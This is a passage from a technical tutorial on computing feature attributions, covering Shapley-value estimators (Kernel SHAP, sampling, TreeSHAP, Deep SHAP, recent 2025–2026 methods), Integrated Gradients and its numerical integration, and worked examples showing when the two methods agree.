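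where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty coalition and for the coalition of all features, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The fit therefore has to be exact at the baseline and at the input, which fixes φ0 and the sum of the attributions. Software can use these two conditions to eliminate two of the unknowns. Many implementations use very large finite weights instead, which Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, describe as numerically unstable.

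In Model A, a coalition with one member has the weight 2 / (3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, and a coalition with two members has the weight 2 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3. All six corners between the baseline and the input count equally. The Shapley values give g = 1 + 12z1 − 2z2 + 6z3, which fits those corners as follows:

| Features present | Model, v(S) | Explanation, g(S) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 7 | 13 | 6 |
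| {2} | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| {3} | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| {1, 2} | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| {1, 3} | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | −1 | 5 | 6 |

The explanation g differs from the model by 6 at the four corners where only one of x1 and x3 is present, because g includes half of their interaction there and the model includes none.

The squared differences sum to 144, and no other attributions with the same sum give a smaller total. For each feature, the differences at the corners that contain it add up to 12, so moving a little credit from one feature to another raises the squared error at some corners as fast as it lowers it at others. If x1 received the whole interaction, the attributions would be (18, −2, 0). They would match four corners but miss {1} and {1, 2} by 12 each, and the squared differences would sum to 288.

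With more features, the weights are no longer equal. For 10 features, a coalition with one member has a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the weight of a coalition with five members. The weights are symmetric, so a coalition that lacks only one feature also has a weight of 0.1.

LIME solves a similar regression, but its developers chose the weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee proved that the weights above, with squared error and no penalty for complexity, make the solution equal to the Shapley values. While preparing their paper, they found that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

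### The cost of exact values and of sampling

An exact calculation needs the output at every corner, and n features have 2^n corners. That is 1,024 for 10 features, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. Solving Kernel SHAP's regression adds a number of steps proportional to n³, which is small by comparison. Averaging over baselines multiplies the number of model runs, because each v(S) then requires one run per baseline.

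Treating groups of features as single features reduces the computation. For example, Fumagalli and colleagues divided each photograph in one test into 16 patches and explained the patches instead of the pixels. This left 65,536 corners, few enough to calculate them all, but the attributions then describe whole patches.

For larger problems, the usual solution is to sample random orders of the features, apply the procedure described above to each order, and average the results. According to *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which explains the behaviour of robot-control models, L orders of n features require L(n + 1) evaluations of the value function. For 20 features and 128 orders, that is 2,688 evaluations instead of about a million. In the paper's test on artificial problems with known Shapley values, 128 orders gave a mean absolute error below 0.03.

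Kernel SHAP can also work from a sample of coalitions, and each evaluation helps to estimate every feature's attribution. Lundberg and Lee compared the two approaches on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model, especially when it used a form of regression that favours small or zero attributions.

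Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that, for both approaches, the error of a sampled estimate falls in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so an estimate ten times as accurate needs a hundred times as many samples. Their result also lets a user estimate the size of the error from the sample itself. In a test of the regression with four features and 1,000 repetitions, the predicted error closely matched the actual error even at the smallest sample size, 256.

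### Sampling in pairs

A simple way to make both approaches more accurate is to pair each sampled order with its reverse and each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of features that the coalition lacks.

For Model A, averaging the results from a single order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values. The order 1, 2, 3 gives (6, −2, 12), the reverse gives (18, −2, 0), and their average is (12, −2, 6). Reversing the order changes which of any two features comes first, so each receives their interaction once, and averaging gives each half of it. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single pair of orders is exact whenever no interaction involves more than two features.

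Averaging one feature order with its reverse does not give the Shapley values when three features interact. For f = x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the order 1, 2, 3 assigns the whole output to x3, and the reverse order assigns it all to x1. The average is (1/2, 0, 1/2), while the Shapley values are 1/3 each. More pairs of orders are then needed.

Mayer and Wüthrich proved the same exactness for Kernel SHAP with paired coalitions, once the sample contains enough different coalitions to solve the regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains this by showing that paired Kernel SHAP, which fits terms only for single features, gives the same Shapley values as a regression that also has a term for every pair of features. Mayer and Wüthrich still prefer sampling orders, because paired orders, unlike paired regression, recover the additive parts of a value function exactly.

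Fumagalli and colleagues found a more general reason for the improvement. Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S). Model A has four such differences:

- 17 − 1 = 16 between all features and none
- 7 − (−1) = 8 between {1} and {2, 3}
- 5 − 1 = 4 between {1, 2} and {3}
- 19 − (−1) = 20 between {1, 3} and {2}.

The Shapley value of x1 is (16 + 8)/3 + (4 + 20)/6 = 12. Adding the same amount to the outputs of a coalition and its complement would not change this value. If coalitions aren't paired with their complements, the regression also has to fit such changes, which add noise to the estimates. Pairing halves the number of independent samples, and Fumagalli and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to help, though it did on every data set they tested.

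### Exact shortcuts for trees and other models

Some models have a structure that makes exact Shapley values fast to compute. In a decision tree, the input meets the conditions along the path to one leaf, and the tree predicts that leaf's value. The tree is therefore a sum of its leaves, each contributing its value when its conditions hold and zero otherwise. Its Shapley values are the sums of those calculated for each leaf.

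For example, suppose a corner reaches a leaf with value 12 only if x1 and x3 have their actual values and x2 has its baseline value. Then x1 adds 12 if it joins after x3 but before x2, because it meets the last remaining condition. This happens in one of the six orders, so x1's share is 12/6 = 2, and x3's share is also 2 by the same reasoning. If x2 joins after both of them, it breaks a condition and adds −12. This happens in two of the six orders, so x2's share is −4. The shares sum to zero because neither the baseline nor the input reaches this leaf.

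For a decision tree, the amount of computation grows with the number of leaves and the length of their paths, rather than doubling with each added feature. A random forest averages its trees' predictions, so its Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the averages of the trees' Shapley values.

TreeSHAP is the best-known algorithm for trees, but the name is used for versions with different value functions, so two exact calculations for the same tree can disagree. Fumagalli and colleagues use a version that averages over baselines. Mayer and Wüthrich describe one based on conditional expectations and note that its results usually differ from those of Kernel SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi found the original assumptions unclear and asked Lundberg, who explained that the features implicitly follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

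Fumagalli and colleagues list similar shortcuts for linear models, nearest-neighbour methods, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. Lundberg and Lee give one for the maximum of n inputs that takes time proportional to n². In their prize problem, three men scored 5, 4 and 0 points and together won 5 dollars, one for each point of the best score. The first two men split the first 4 dollars equally and the first man gets the fifth, so the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0.

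General neural networks have no such shortcut. *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents an algorithm that computes provable bounds on their Shapley values. The algorithm found exact values on data sets where this was previously infeasible, which can be used to check sampling methods.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods for estimating Shapley values follow the pattern of Kernel SHAP. They evaluate a sample of coalitions, fit a simpler function to the outputs, and calculate the Shapley values of that function exactly. They differ in which coalitions they sample and what kind of function they fit.

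Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, fits the same linear function as Kernel SHAP but samples coalitions according to how strongly each one influences the regression. This gives every coalition size the same probability. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that when the outputs are bounded, on the order of n log⁴ n samples are sufficient for Kernel SHAP and n log² n for Leverage SHAP. These are upper limits on the number of samples needed, so they do not by themselves prove that Leverage SHAP is better. However, Leverage SHAP also had smaller errors in Verified SHAP's comparison with exact values for neural networks.

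A linear function cannot represent interactions. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) therefore fit an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled outputs. The ensemble's exact Shapley values can be calculated quickly, but any errors in the fit carry over to them. To correct for this, their method, Tree MSR, uses sampling to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the model's outputs and the trees' outputs, then adds these estimates to the trees' Shapley values. A better fit makes both the correction and its sampling error smaller.

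They tested the methods on eight data sets with 40 evaluations per feature. The average relative squared errors were:

- 0.00148 for sampling over orders
- 0.00088 for Kernel SHAP
- 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP
- 0.00014 for Tree MSR.

Tree MSR's error was about 11 times lower than that of sampling over orders, but the method needs enough samples to train its trees and did worse than Kernel SHAP when there were few samples. The test may also have favoured Tree MSR, because the models explained for the data sets with 30 or more features were random forests, which trees can imitate well. *Verified SHAP* found that Tree MSR's accuracy varied widely between data sets when the models were neural networks.

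Fumagalli and colleagues built on their result about complements in OddSHAP. The method samples coalitions in pairs, uses an ensemble of trees to find the most important interactions, and then fits a regression with terms for the single features and those interactions. They rewrite the value function so that terms with an even number of features have no effect on the Shapley values, and leave these terms out. With fewer than about 10 evaluations per feature, the method uses the Shapley values of the trees instead.

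They compared 11 estimators on eight problems, with about 100 evaluations per feature. The table gives the mean squared errors of five of these estimators on two neural networks, which classified film reviews and photographs, and two tree ensembles, trained on cancer and crime data. FFD-RD, a method from 2025, assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. The errors depend on the scale of each model's output, so they can be compared only within a column, and not with the relative errors above.

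| Method | Reviews, 14 words (×10⁻⁵) | Photographs, 16 patches (×10⁻⁵) | Cancer, 30 features (×10⁻⁵) | Crime, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling over orders | 62 | 12 | 11 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.75 |
| Regression MSR (with trees) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| FFD-RD | 160 | 53 | 0.064 | – |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight problems, but no method was best on all of them. Regression MSR, the general form of Tree MSR, had the lowest error on both neural networks, in contrast to the volatile results in *Verified SHAP*. FFD-RD was the most accurate on the cancer data, but on the neural networks it was much less accurate than sampling over orders. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this difference to interactions among many features, which matter little in their tree ensembles but remain strong in the networks.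 A ranking of estimators on tree models may therefore not hold for neural networks.

All of these methods decide how to sample before they see any outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of coalitions based on the outputs so far. It uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to predict the outputs of the remaining coalitions and how uncertain each prediction is. It then evaluates the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version, ShaplEIG, was accurate with few evaluations but could take hours or days to choose them. ShapleyOG is about as accurate and chooses them up to 1,634 times faster. For the same total computing time, it had a lower average error than the non-adaptive methods when a single evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. For faster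 models, it can be better to spend the time on more evaluations than on choosing them.

### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's faster approximation for neural networks. It calculates Shapley values for the network's small components, rather than evaluating the whole network at many corners, and combines these values by working backwards from the output, as DeepLIFT does. This is fast because many components are linear, take a maximum or have only one input, and their Shapley values have simple formulas.

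The calculation has three steps:

1. For each component, divide each input's Shapley value by that input's change from its reference value. The result is a multiplier, the output change per unit of input change.
2. Multiply the multipliers along each route from a feature to the network's output, and add up the routes.
3. Multiply the total by the feature's own change from its reference value.

The attributions still add up to the change in output, but they are not always the Shapley values of the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with f = x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1) and a zero baseline. Suppose the network first calculates h = x1x2 and then multiplies h by x3. The last component is symmetric in h and x3, so each receives 1/2. x1 and x2 then split h's 1/2 equally. The attributions to x1, x2 and x3 are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, but their Shapley values are 1/3 each because f is symmetric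 in all three features.

The difference arises because the last component receives x1 and x2 only as a single input, h. In the full calculation, x3 can also be added between x1 and x2, and it is last in one third of the orders. With only h and x3 to order, x3 is last in half of them.

A network that instead calculates x1(x2x3) makes the same predictions, but Deep SHAP gives 1/2 to x1 and 1/4 to each of the others. The attributions depend on how the network arranges its calculations as well as on the function it computes. In Model B, if the network multiplies 4x1 by the square of x3, Deep SHAP gives the correct Shapley values, (12, −2, 6). If the network multiplies x1 by x3 and then by 4x3, x3 receives 6 directly and 3 through the first product, so Deep SHAP gives (9, −2, 9).

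Deep SHAP's error can appear even in a single unit of an ordinary network, such as one that outputs 2x1 + x2 − 2 when this sum is positive and zero otherwise. At the input (1, 1), the sum and the output are both 1. With a zero baseline, neither feature alone makes the sum positive, so the output comes entirely from their interaction and each feature's Shapley value is 1/2. Deep SHAP treats the sum and the cut-off at zero as separate components. The sum rises by 3, from −2 to 1, and x1 accounts for 2 of that 3, so Deep SHAP gives 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2.

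## Computing Integrated Gradients for the same prediction

Baseline Shapley uses only the model's outputs at the corners, whereas Integrated Gradients (IG) uses the model's gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The output may respond strongly to a feature on one part of that line and not at all on another, so the gradient at a single point is not enough.

### What a single gradient misses

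Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. As x rises from 0 to 1, f also rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, x accounts for the whole change in output, yet the gradient at 2 is zero, and so is the gradient multiplied by the feature's value.

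This flattening, called saturation, is common in classifiers. Once a network's score for "elephant" is close to its maximum, small changes to the picture barely affect it, so the gradient is small even for the pixels that raised the score.

Gradient times input, the product of a feature's gradient and its value, can also be too large. Model A's products total 28 instead of 16 because the gradients for x1 and x3 grow along the line from the baseline to the input, so the gradients at the input overstate the effect of the whole change. Averaging the gradients along the line corrects both kinds of error.

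### The formula and its completeness

Let x be the input and x′ the baseline. The IG attribution of feature i is

φi = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xi at the point x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The number α is the fraction of the line covered so far, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Because α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is simply the feature's average gradient on the line. With a baseline of zero, the formula becomes

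φi = xi × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xi at the point αx] dα

In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output.

In this notation, the proof of completeness is short. The output at fraction α is F(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)), and by the chain rule it changes at the rate

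F′(α) = Σ (xi − x′i) × [∂f/∂xi at the point x′ + α(x − x′)]

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(input) − f(baseline) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the attributions on the right.

The function has to be continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling units meet this condition. An isolated kink doesn't affect the average gradient along the line because it is only one point, but a jump causes a problem because the average leaves out the change in output there.

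For Models A and B, the point on the line at fraction α is (3α, 2α, α). The gradient of Model A is (2 + 4x3, −1, 4x1), which equals (2 + 4α, −1, 12α) on the line. The average of α between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so the average gradient is (4, −1, 6). Multiplying each component by the change in the corresponding input (3, 2 and 1) gives attributions of (12, −2, 6).

The gradient of Model B is (2 + 4x3², −1, 8x1x3), which equals (2 + 4α², −1, 24α²) on the line. The average of α² is 1/3, so the average gradient is (10/3, −1, 8) and the attributions are (10, −2, 8). Both models' attributions sum to 16. The two models have the same Shapley values, (12, −2, 6), but only Model A's attributions equal them.

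### Replacing the integral with a sum

For most neural networks the integral has no usable formula. Software therefore calculates the gradient at m points on the line and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each:

φi ≈ (xi − x′i) × (1/m) × Σ [∂f/∂xi at the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)], for k = 1, …, m

With four steps, the calculation for Model B is:

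| α | Gradient for x1 | Gradient for x2 | Gradient for x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.25 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 4.25 | −1 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 6 | −1 | 24 |
| Average | 3.875 | −1 | 11.25 |
| Attribution | 11.625 | −2 | 11.25 |

The total is 20.875, almost 5 more than the correct 16. It is too high because the gradients of x1 and x3 rise along the line, so they are highest at the end of each step. With m steps, the surplus for Model B is exactly 18/m + 6/m², so doubling the number of steps roughly halves it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tested a variant of IG that follows causal relations among the features, using artificial data with 100 features. Each doubling of the steps also roughly halved the error in that test, although part of the error came from a further approximation that ordinary IG does not need.

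Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step is more accurate and takes no extra computation. For Model B the error is then 3/m², so doubling the number of steps divides it by four.

| Rule | Points | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of each step | 4 | 11.63 | −2 | 11.25 | 20.875 |
| End of each step | 50 | 10.12 | −2 | 8.24 | 16.36 |
| Middle of each step | 4 | 9.94 | −2 | 7.88 | 15.81 |
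| Gauss–Legendre | 2 | 10 | −2 | 8 | 16 |

Gauss–Legendre integration sets both the positions and the weights of the points. With m points, it is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. Model A's gradient along the line has degree 1, so one point at α = 0.5 is enough. Model B's gradient has degree 2, so it needs two points, at α ≈ 0.211 and α ≈ 0.789.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) build on this fact in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. They design a graph neural network, a type of model for data such as molecules, whose output is a polynomial in its inputs. With L nonlinear blocks, the gradient on the line has a degree of at most 2^L − 1, so 2^(L−1) points give exact attributions, or four points for three blocks. This restricts the model, because they replace ReLU units and the usual normalisation with polynomial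 or linear operations. They also explain the score before its conversion into a probability.

They also describe a result by Hesse and colleagues for networks that have no constant terms and whose output scales in proportion to the input. In such a network, the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, so multiplying the input by a single gradient gives the exact IG attributions.

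Better integration rules help less with ordinary ReLU networks, because the networks' gradients jump. Suppose the input in the ReLU example is 3 instead of 2. The correct attribution is still 1, but the midpoint rule gives 0.75 with 4 steps, 0.9 with 10 and 1.02 with 50. The rule treats the whole step containing the jump as either steep or flat, so it can be wrong by up to half a step in either direction. The error therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/m, as it does when the gradients are taken at the ends of the steps.

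Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, offers five integration rules. Its implementation of Integrated Gradients uses Gauss–Legendre with 50 points by default. Implementations that use different rules can give slightly different attributions for the same model, input and baseline, even with the same number of steps.

### The convergence check

Running the model once on the input and once on the baseline gives the correct total, f(input) − f(baseline), without any integration. The difference between this total and the sum of the approximate attributions is the error in the total. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend that developers compare the two and increase the number of steps if they do not approximately agree. Captum can return the difference, which it calls the "convergence delta", along with the attributions. In Captum's example with 100 steps, the delta is about 0.006, while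 the two largest attributions are 3.34 and −1.34.

For Model B, the gap is 4.875 (30 per cent of the true difference) with four right endpoints and 0.36 (about 2 per cent) with 50. The percentage makes models with different scales comparable, but it is unreliable when the outputs at the baseline and the input are nearly equal.

A large gap means that some attributions are wrong, but attributions can also be wrong when the gap is small, because errors of opposite sign cancel. For example, the function f = x1²x2 − x1x2² has output 0 at both the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, the gradients are α² for x1 and −α² for x2, so the correct attributions are 1/3 and −1/3. A single step using the gradient at the input gives 1 and −1, three times the correct values, yet the gap is zero. The gap is zero for any number of steps, so it can't be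 used to tell whether more are needed.

Repeating the calculation with more steps and comparing each feature's attribution addresses this weakness. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the forecasts of graph-based Earth-system models, reports the correlation between attributions calculated with m and with 2m steps alongside the completeness gap. However, correlation ignores scale. In the example above, going from one step to two shrinks the attributions from ±1 to ±0.625, yet the correlation between the two sets is 1, so the differences in attribution also need checking.

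*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures those differences. It divides an image classifier's output among the routes through the network and takes each route's contribution at 512 steps as the reference. At 64 steps, the errors of individual contributions were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. The gap in the total was below 1 per cent even with the fewest steps tested, so someone checking only that gap might have stopped at fewer than 64.

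The gap also cannot identify a poor baseline or distinguish IG from other complete methods. For Model B, the IG attributions (10, −2, 8) and the Shapley values (12, −2, 6) both have a gap of zero.

### The number of gradients

Each point on the line requires one gradient calculation, a forward and a backward pass through the network. This gives the gradient for every feature, so the amount of computation depends on the number of steps and not directly on the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with sampling orders for a picture of 100 × 100 pixels. A single order requires about 10,000 runs of the model, one for each pixel, whereas IG requires 20 to 300 gradients in total. The points do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can calculate the gradients for many of them at once.

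In their experience, 20 to 300 steps bring the total to within 5 per cent of its exact value. Model B needs 23 steps to reach that accuracy with right endpoints, but only two with midpoints. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for their translation model, which was highly nonlinear.

Some later work has needed fewer steps, and some has needed more. In one case, *GNN-VIEW* recovered 99.42 per cent of the change in a temperature forecast with four steps, and it recommends eight for users with a local graphics processor. For language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. The gap stopped shrinking noticeably at about 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but the Qwen model converged more slowly, so the experiments used 1,000 steps for it.

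Using several baselines multiplies the number of gradients to compute. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty, used 128 baselines. It computed gradients at 512 points for 123 of them and at 2,048 points for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradients, not counting preliminary runs and checks. The 2017 range is therefore a reasonable place to start, but the final number of points has to be based on the convergence check.

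Gradient times input needs only one gradient. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared it with IG on three artificial classification tasks with 20 features. IG with 50 steps took about 2 seconds per test set, compared with 0.01 seconds for gradient times input. On the linear task, IG's average rank correlation with the known attributions was 0.56, compared with 0.52 for gradient times input. On the two nonlinear tasks, the methods scored almost the same. But these scores cannot show whether integrating gives a better explanation, because Katakam calculated the "true" attributions by applying gradient times input to the function that generated the data.

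### Models without a useful gradient

IG requires a differentiable model, which rules out decision trees and ensembles of them, such as random forests. A tree's output is constant within each leaf's region and jumps at the borders. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so IG would give every feature zero even if the prediction had changed from 0 to 12. The convergence check would show a gap of 12, and using more steps would not reduce it. For trees, the exact shortcuts for computing Shapley values are fast and need no gradients.

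The same problem can arise inside a larger system. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* points out that banks' risk models often sort continuous quantities, such as loan balances, into buckets, which turns a smooth input into a step function. Other changes, such as replacing one version of a model's code with another, have no intermediate states. The paper recommends using Shapley values for such inputs, even if IG handles the continuous ones. A user could also approximate the system with a smooth model, but the attributions would then describe the approximation.

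IG also needs access to the model's gradients. A service that returns only predictions allows Shapley sampling but not IG.

### Expected gradients and GradientSHAP

Expected gradients, the average of IG over many baselines, would normally require a separate integral for each one. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid this by combining both averages in one formula:

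φi = E[ (xi − bi) × (∂f/∂xi at the point b + α(x − b)) ]

Here b is a baseline drawn at random from a data set, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. Each sample needs one gradient, and the average over many samples approaches the IG attributions averaged over baselines. These averaged attributions sum to f(input) minus the average output at the baselines.

Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients for use during training, where they add a penalty that pushes a model towards attributions with a desired property, such as similar values for neighbouring pixels. Standard IG would need many extra gradients at every training step. With expected gradients, a single random sample is enough because the errors average out over thousands of steps.

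They also tested expected gradients as an explanation method, using 18 measures on artificial data with correlated features. It scored higher than standard IG on 17 of them, usually by about 2 per cent. Many of the measures differ only in how they replace removed features, but the significance test treats all 18 as independent, so it probably overstates the evidence.

Two widely used libraries offer expected gradients under names that suggest Shapley values. The documentation of SHAP, the package that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, describes its GradientExplainer as an adaptation of IG to approximate SHAP values. Captum likewise describes its *GradientShap* as approximating SHAP values, and papers repeat the description. For example, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) introduces GradientSHAP as an approximation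 of "Shapley-style attributions".

The name is partly justified because the method, like SHAP, averages over background data. Its attributions therefore have the same total as Shapley values that use the average over baselines. But it divides that total among the features by IG's rule. If zero is the only baseline, its estimates for Model B converge to (10, −2, 8) as the user draws more samples, not to the Shapley values (12, −2, 6).

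More baselines do not remove the difference. Suppose that half of the baselines are (0, 0, 0) and half are (1, 1, 1). From the second baseline, x3 does not change, and both methods give Model B's features (12, −1, 0). The average output at the baselines is (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5, which leaves 13.5 to divide:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 11 | −1.5 | 4 | 13.5 |
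| Shapley values, average over baselines | 12 | −1.5 | 3 | 13.5 |

According to Captum, the approximation holds if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear. Independence makes the average over baselines equal to the conditional expectation, but it does not affect how IG splits an interaction. A linear explanation model does not guarantee agreement either, because Shapley values and IG both produce one for Model B and still disagree. Cedro and Chlebus instead describe the assumption as the model behaving approximately linearly between the baseline and the input. The two methods then approximately agree, because the gradients barely change along the line.

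Random sampling also adds error. With a zero baseline, one sample for Model B gives x3 an attribution between 0 and 24, depending on α, and the average is 8. The standard error is about 3.2 with Captum's default of five samples and about 0.5 with SHAP's default of 200. Fifty evenly spaced midpoints would bring the error below 0.001, so with a single baseline there is little reason to choose the points at random.

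Both libraries can also add random noise to the input, but neither does so by default. With noise, the attributions explain an average over slightly altered inputs, so their sum may not match the output for the original input.

### Other paths from the baseline to the input

The straight line is one of many possible routes. Let γ(α) be any smooth path that starts at the baseline and ends at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of a path method as

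φi = ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xi at the point γ(α)] × γi′(α) dα

where γi′(α) is the speed at which feature i moves. Every path method is complete, by the same proof as for the straight line, but different paths can give different attributions. For example, if x3 follows α² while x1 and x2 move at a constant speed, Model A's attributions become (10, −2, 8) instead of (12, −2, 6). Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats interchangeable features alike.

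*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that weighting some parts of a path more heavily than others generally breaks completeness. For example, weighting the gradients on Model A's straight line by 2α, which favours points near the input, gives attributions of (14, −2, 8), which sum to 20.

A path can also depend on the model. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues address the noise in IG's explanations of images, where irrelevant background pixels often receive noticeable attributions. They trace some of this noise to points on the straight line where the model has large gradients in directions that hardly affect the output along the line. Their method, Guided IG, is designed to avoid such points. At each step, it moves only the features with the smallest absolute gradients, for example the lowest 10 per cent, towards their final values. It repeats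 this until every feature has reached its final value.

In Model A, the gradient at the baseline is (2, −1, 0). If Guided IG moves one feature at a time, x3 moves first. Its gradient stays at zero because x1 is zero, so its attribution is 0. The gradients of x1 and x2 are now 6 and −1, so x2 moves next and receives −2. Finally, x1 moves from 0 to 3 and receives 18. The resulting attribution, (18, −2, 0), is complete but assigns the entire interaction to x1.

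Making the path pass through evenly spaced points on the straight line, which Kapishnikov and colleagues call anchors, keeps it closer to that line. With one anchor halfway, Model A's attributions return to (12, −2, 6).

"Guided Integrated Gradients: An Adaptive Path Method for Removing Noise" tests whether high attributions fall inside the regions that people marked as relevant, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one network trained on everyday photographs, Guided IG without anchors scored 0.712 and IG scored 0.655. A simple edge detector, which does not use the model, scored 0.610, so the test partly rewards methods that outline objects. On retinal scans, Guided IG scored 0.619 without anchors and 0.863 with 20 anchors, compared with 0.833 for IG. Unlike IG, Guided IG cannot run the steps for a single input in parallel, because each step depends on the gradients at the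 previous one.

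## How the two methods are connected, and when they give the same numbers

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions for Model A, (12, −2, 6). For Model B, which differs only in the square on x3, IG gives (10, −2, 8) instead. The two methods agree on a whole class of models that includes Model A, whatever the baseline and the input. Outside that class, IG still produces exact Shapley values when applied to a different function built from the model's outputs at the corners, and Shapley values approach IG attributions as the user splits each feature into smaller and smaller parts.

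### Additive models

In an additive model, a feature's Shapley value and its IG attribution both equal the change in that feature's own term, fi(input) − fi(baseline). IG gives this result because the gradient for xi is the slope of fi, which depends only on xi, and integrating that slope from xi's baseline value to its actual value gives the change in fi. For example, take x1² + 3x2 at (3, 2) with a zero baseline. At fraction α of the line from the baseline to the input, the slope of x1² is 6α, which averages 3, so x1 receives 3 × 3 = 9. The slope of 3x2 is always 3, so x2 receives 2 × 3 = 6. The Shapley values are also 9 and 6, because x1² rises from 0 to 9 and 3x2 rises from 0 to 6.

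*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) states this result for any additive model whose functions are differentiable. These models include linear regression, polynomial regression without cross terms, and generalized additive models.

The result applies to the fitted model, which may not be additive even if the process behind the data is. Feng and colleagues generated 10,000 data points from an additive function of five features, added noise, and fitted a ReLU network. They compared the two methods on 100 inputs. The attributions differed slightly, although they would have been identical for the original function. Apart from numerical error, such differences can only come from interactions that the network learned and the original function lacks. Feng and colleagues did not consider the differences substantial.

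### Products

For f = x1x2, the effect of changing x1 is its change times the current value of x2. In Baseline Shapley, x2 has its baseline value in one order and its actual value in the other, so on average it is halfway between them. On IG's line, x2 moves at a constant speed from one value to the other, so its average is also halfway. With x as the input and x′ as the baseline, both methods therefore give x1

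φ1 = (x1 − x′1) × (x′2 + x2)/2

With more features the two averages are less obviously equal. Feng and colleagues prove that they are for the product of n features, f = x1x2…xn. The gradient for feature j is the product of the other n − 1 features. At fraction α of the line, each of these has the value

(1 − α)x′i + αxi

Multiplying out the n − 1 brackets means choosing either the baseline part or the actual part from each one. This gives one term for every coalition S that does not contain j. If S has k features, its term is

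α^k (1 − α)^(n−1−k) × (actual values of the features in S) × (baseline values of the rest)

Here "the rest" leaves out feature j itself. Only the powers of α and 1 − α change along the line, so only they need integrating:

∫₀¹ α^k (1 − α)^(n−1−k) dα = k! (n − 1 − k)! / n!

The right-hand side is the Shapley weight of a coalition with k features. The marginal contribution of feature j to S is the feature's change, xj − x′j, times the same product of actual and baseline values. The IG formula therefore matches the subset formula for Shapley values term by term.

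The integral is known as Euler's integral or the Beta integral, and repeated integration by parts gives its value. A probability argument explains why it equals the Shapley weight. Suppose each feature arrives at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. If feature j arrives at time α, each other feature has already arrived with probability α, so the probability that the k features in S have arrived and the other n − 1 − k have not is α^k (1 − α)^(n−1−k). Averaging over α gives the probability that exactly the features in S arrive before j. All n! arrival orders are equally likely, and exactly the features in S come before j in k! (n − 1 − k)! of them, so this probability is k! (n − 1 − k)!/n!, which is the Shapley weight.

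With three features, the integrals of (1 − α)², α(1 − α) and α² are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. These are the weights in the earlier calculation of Model A's Shapley values.

### Multilinear functions

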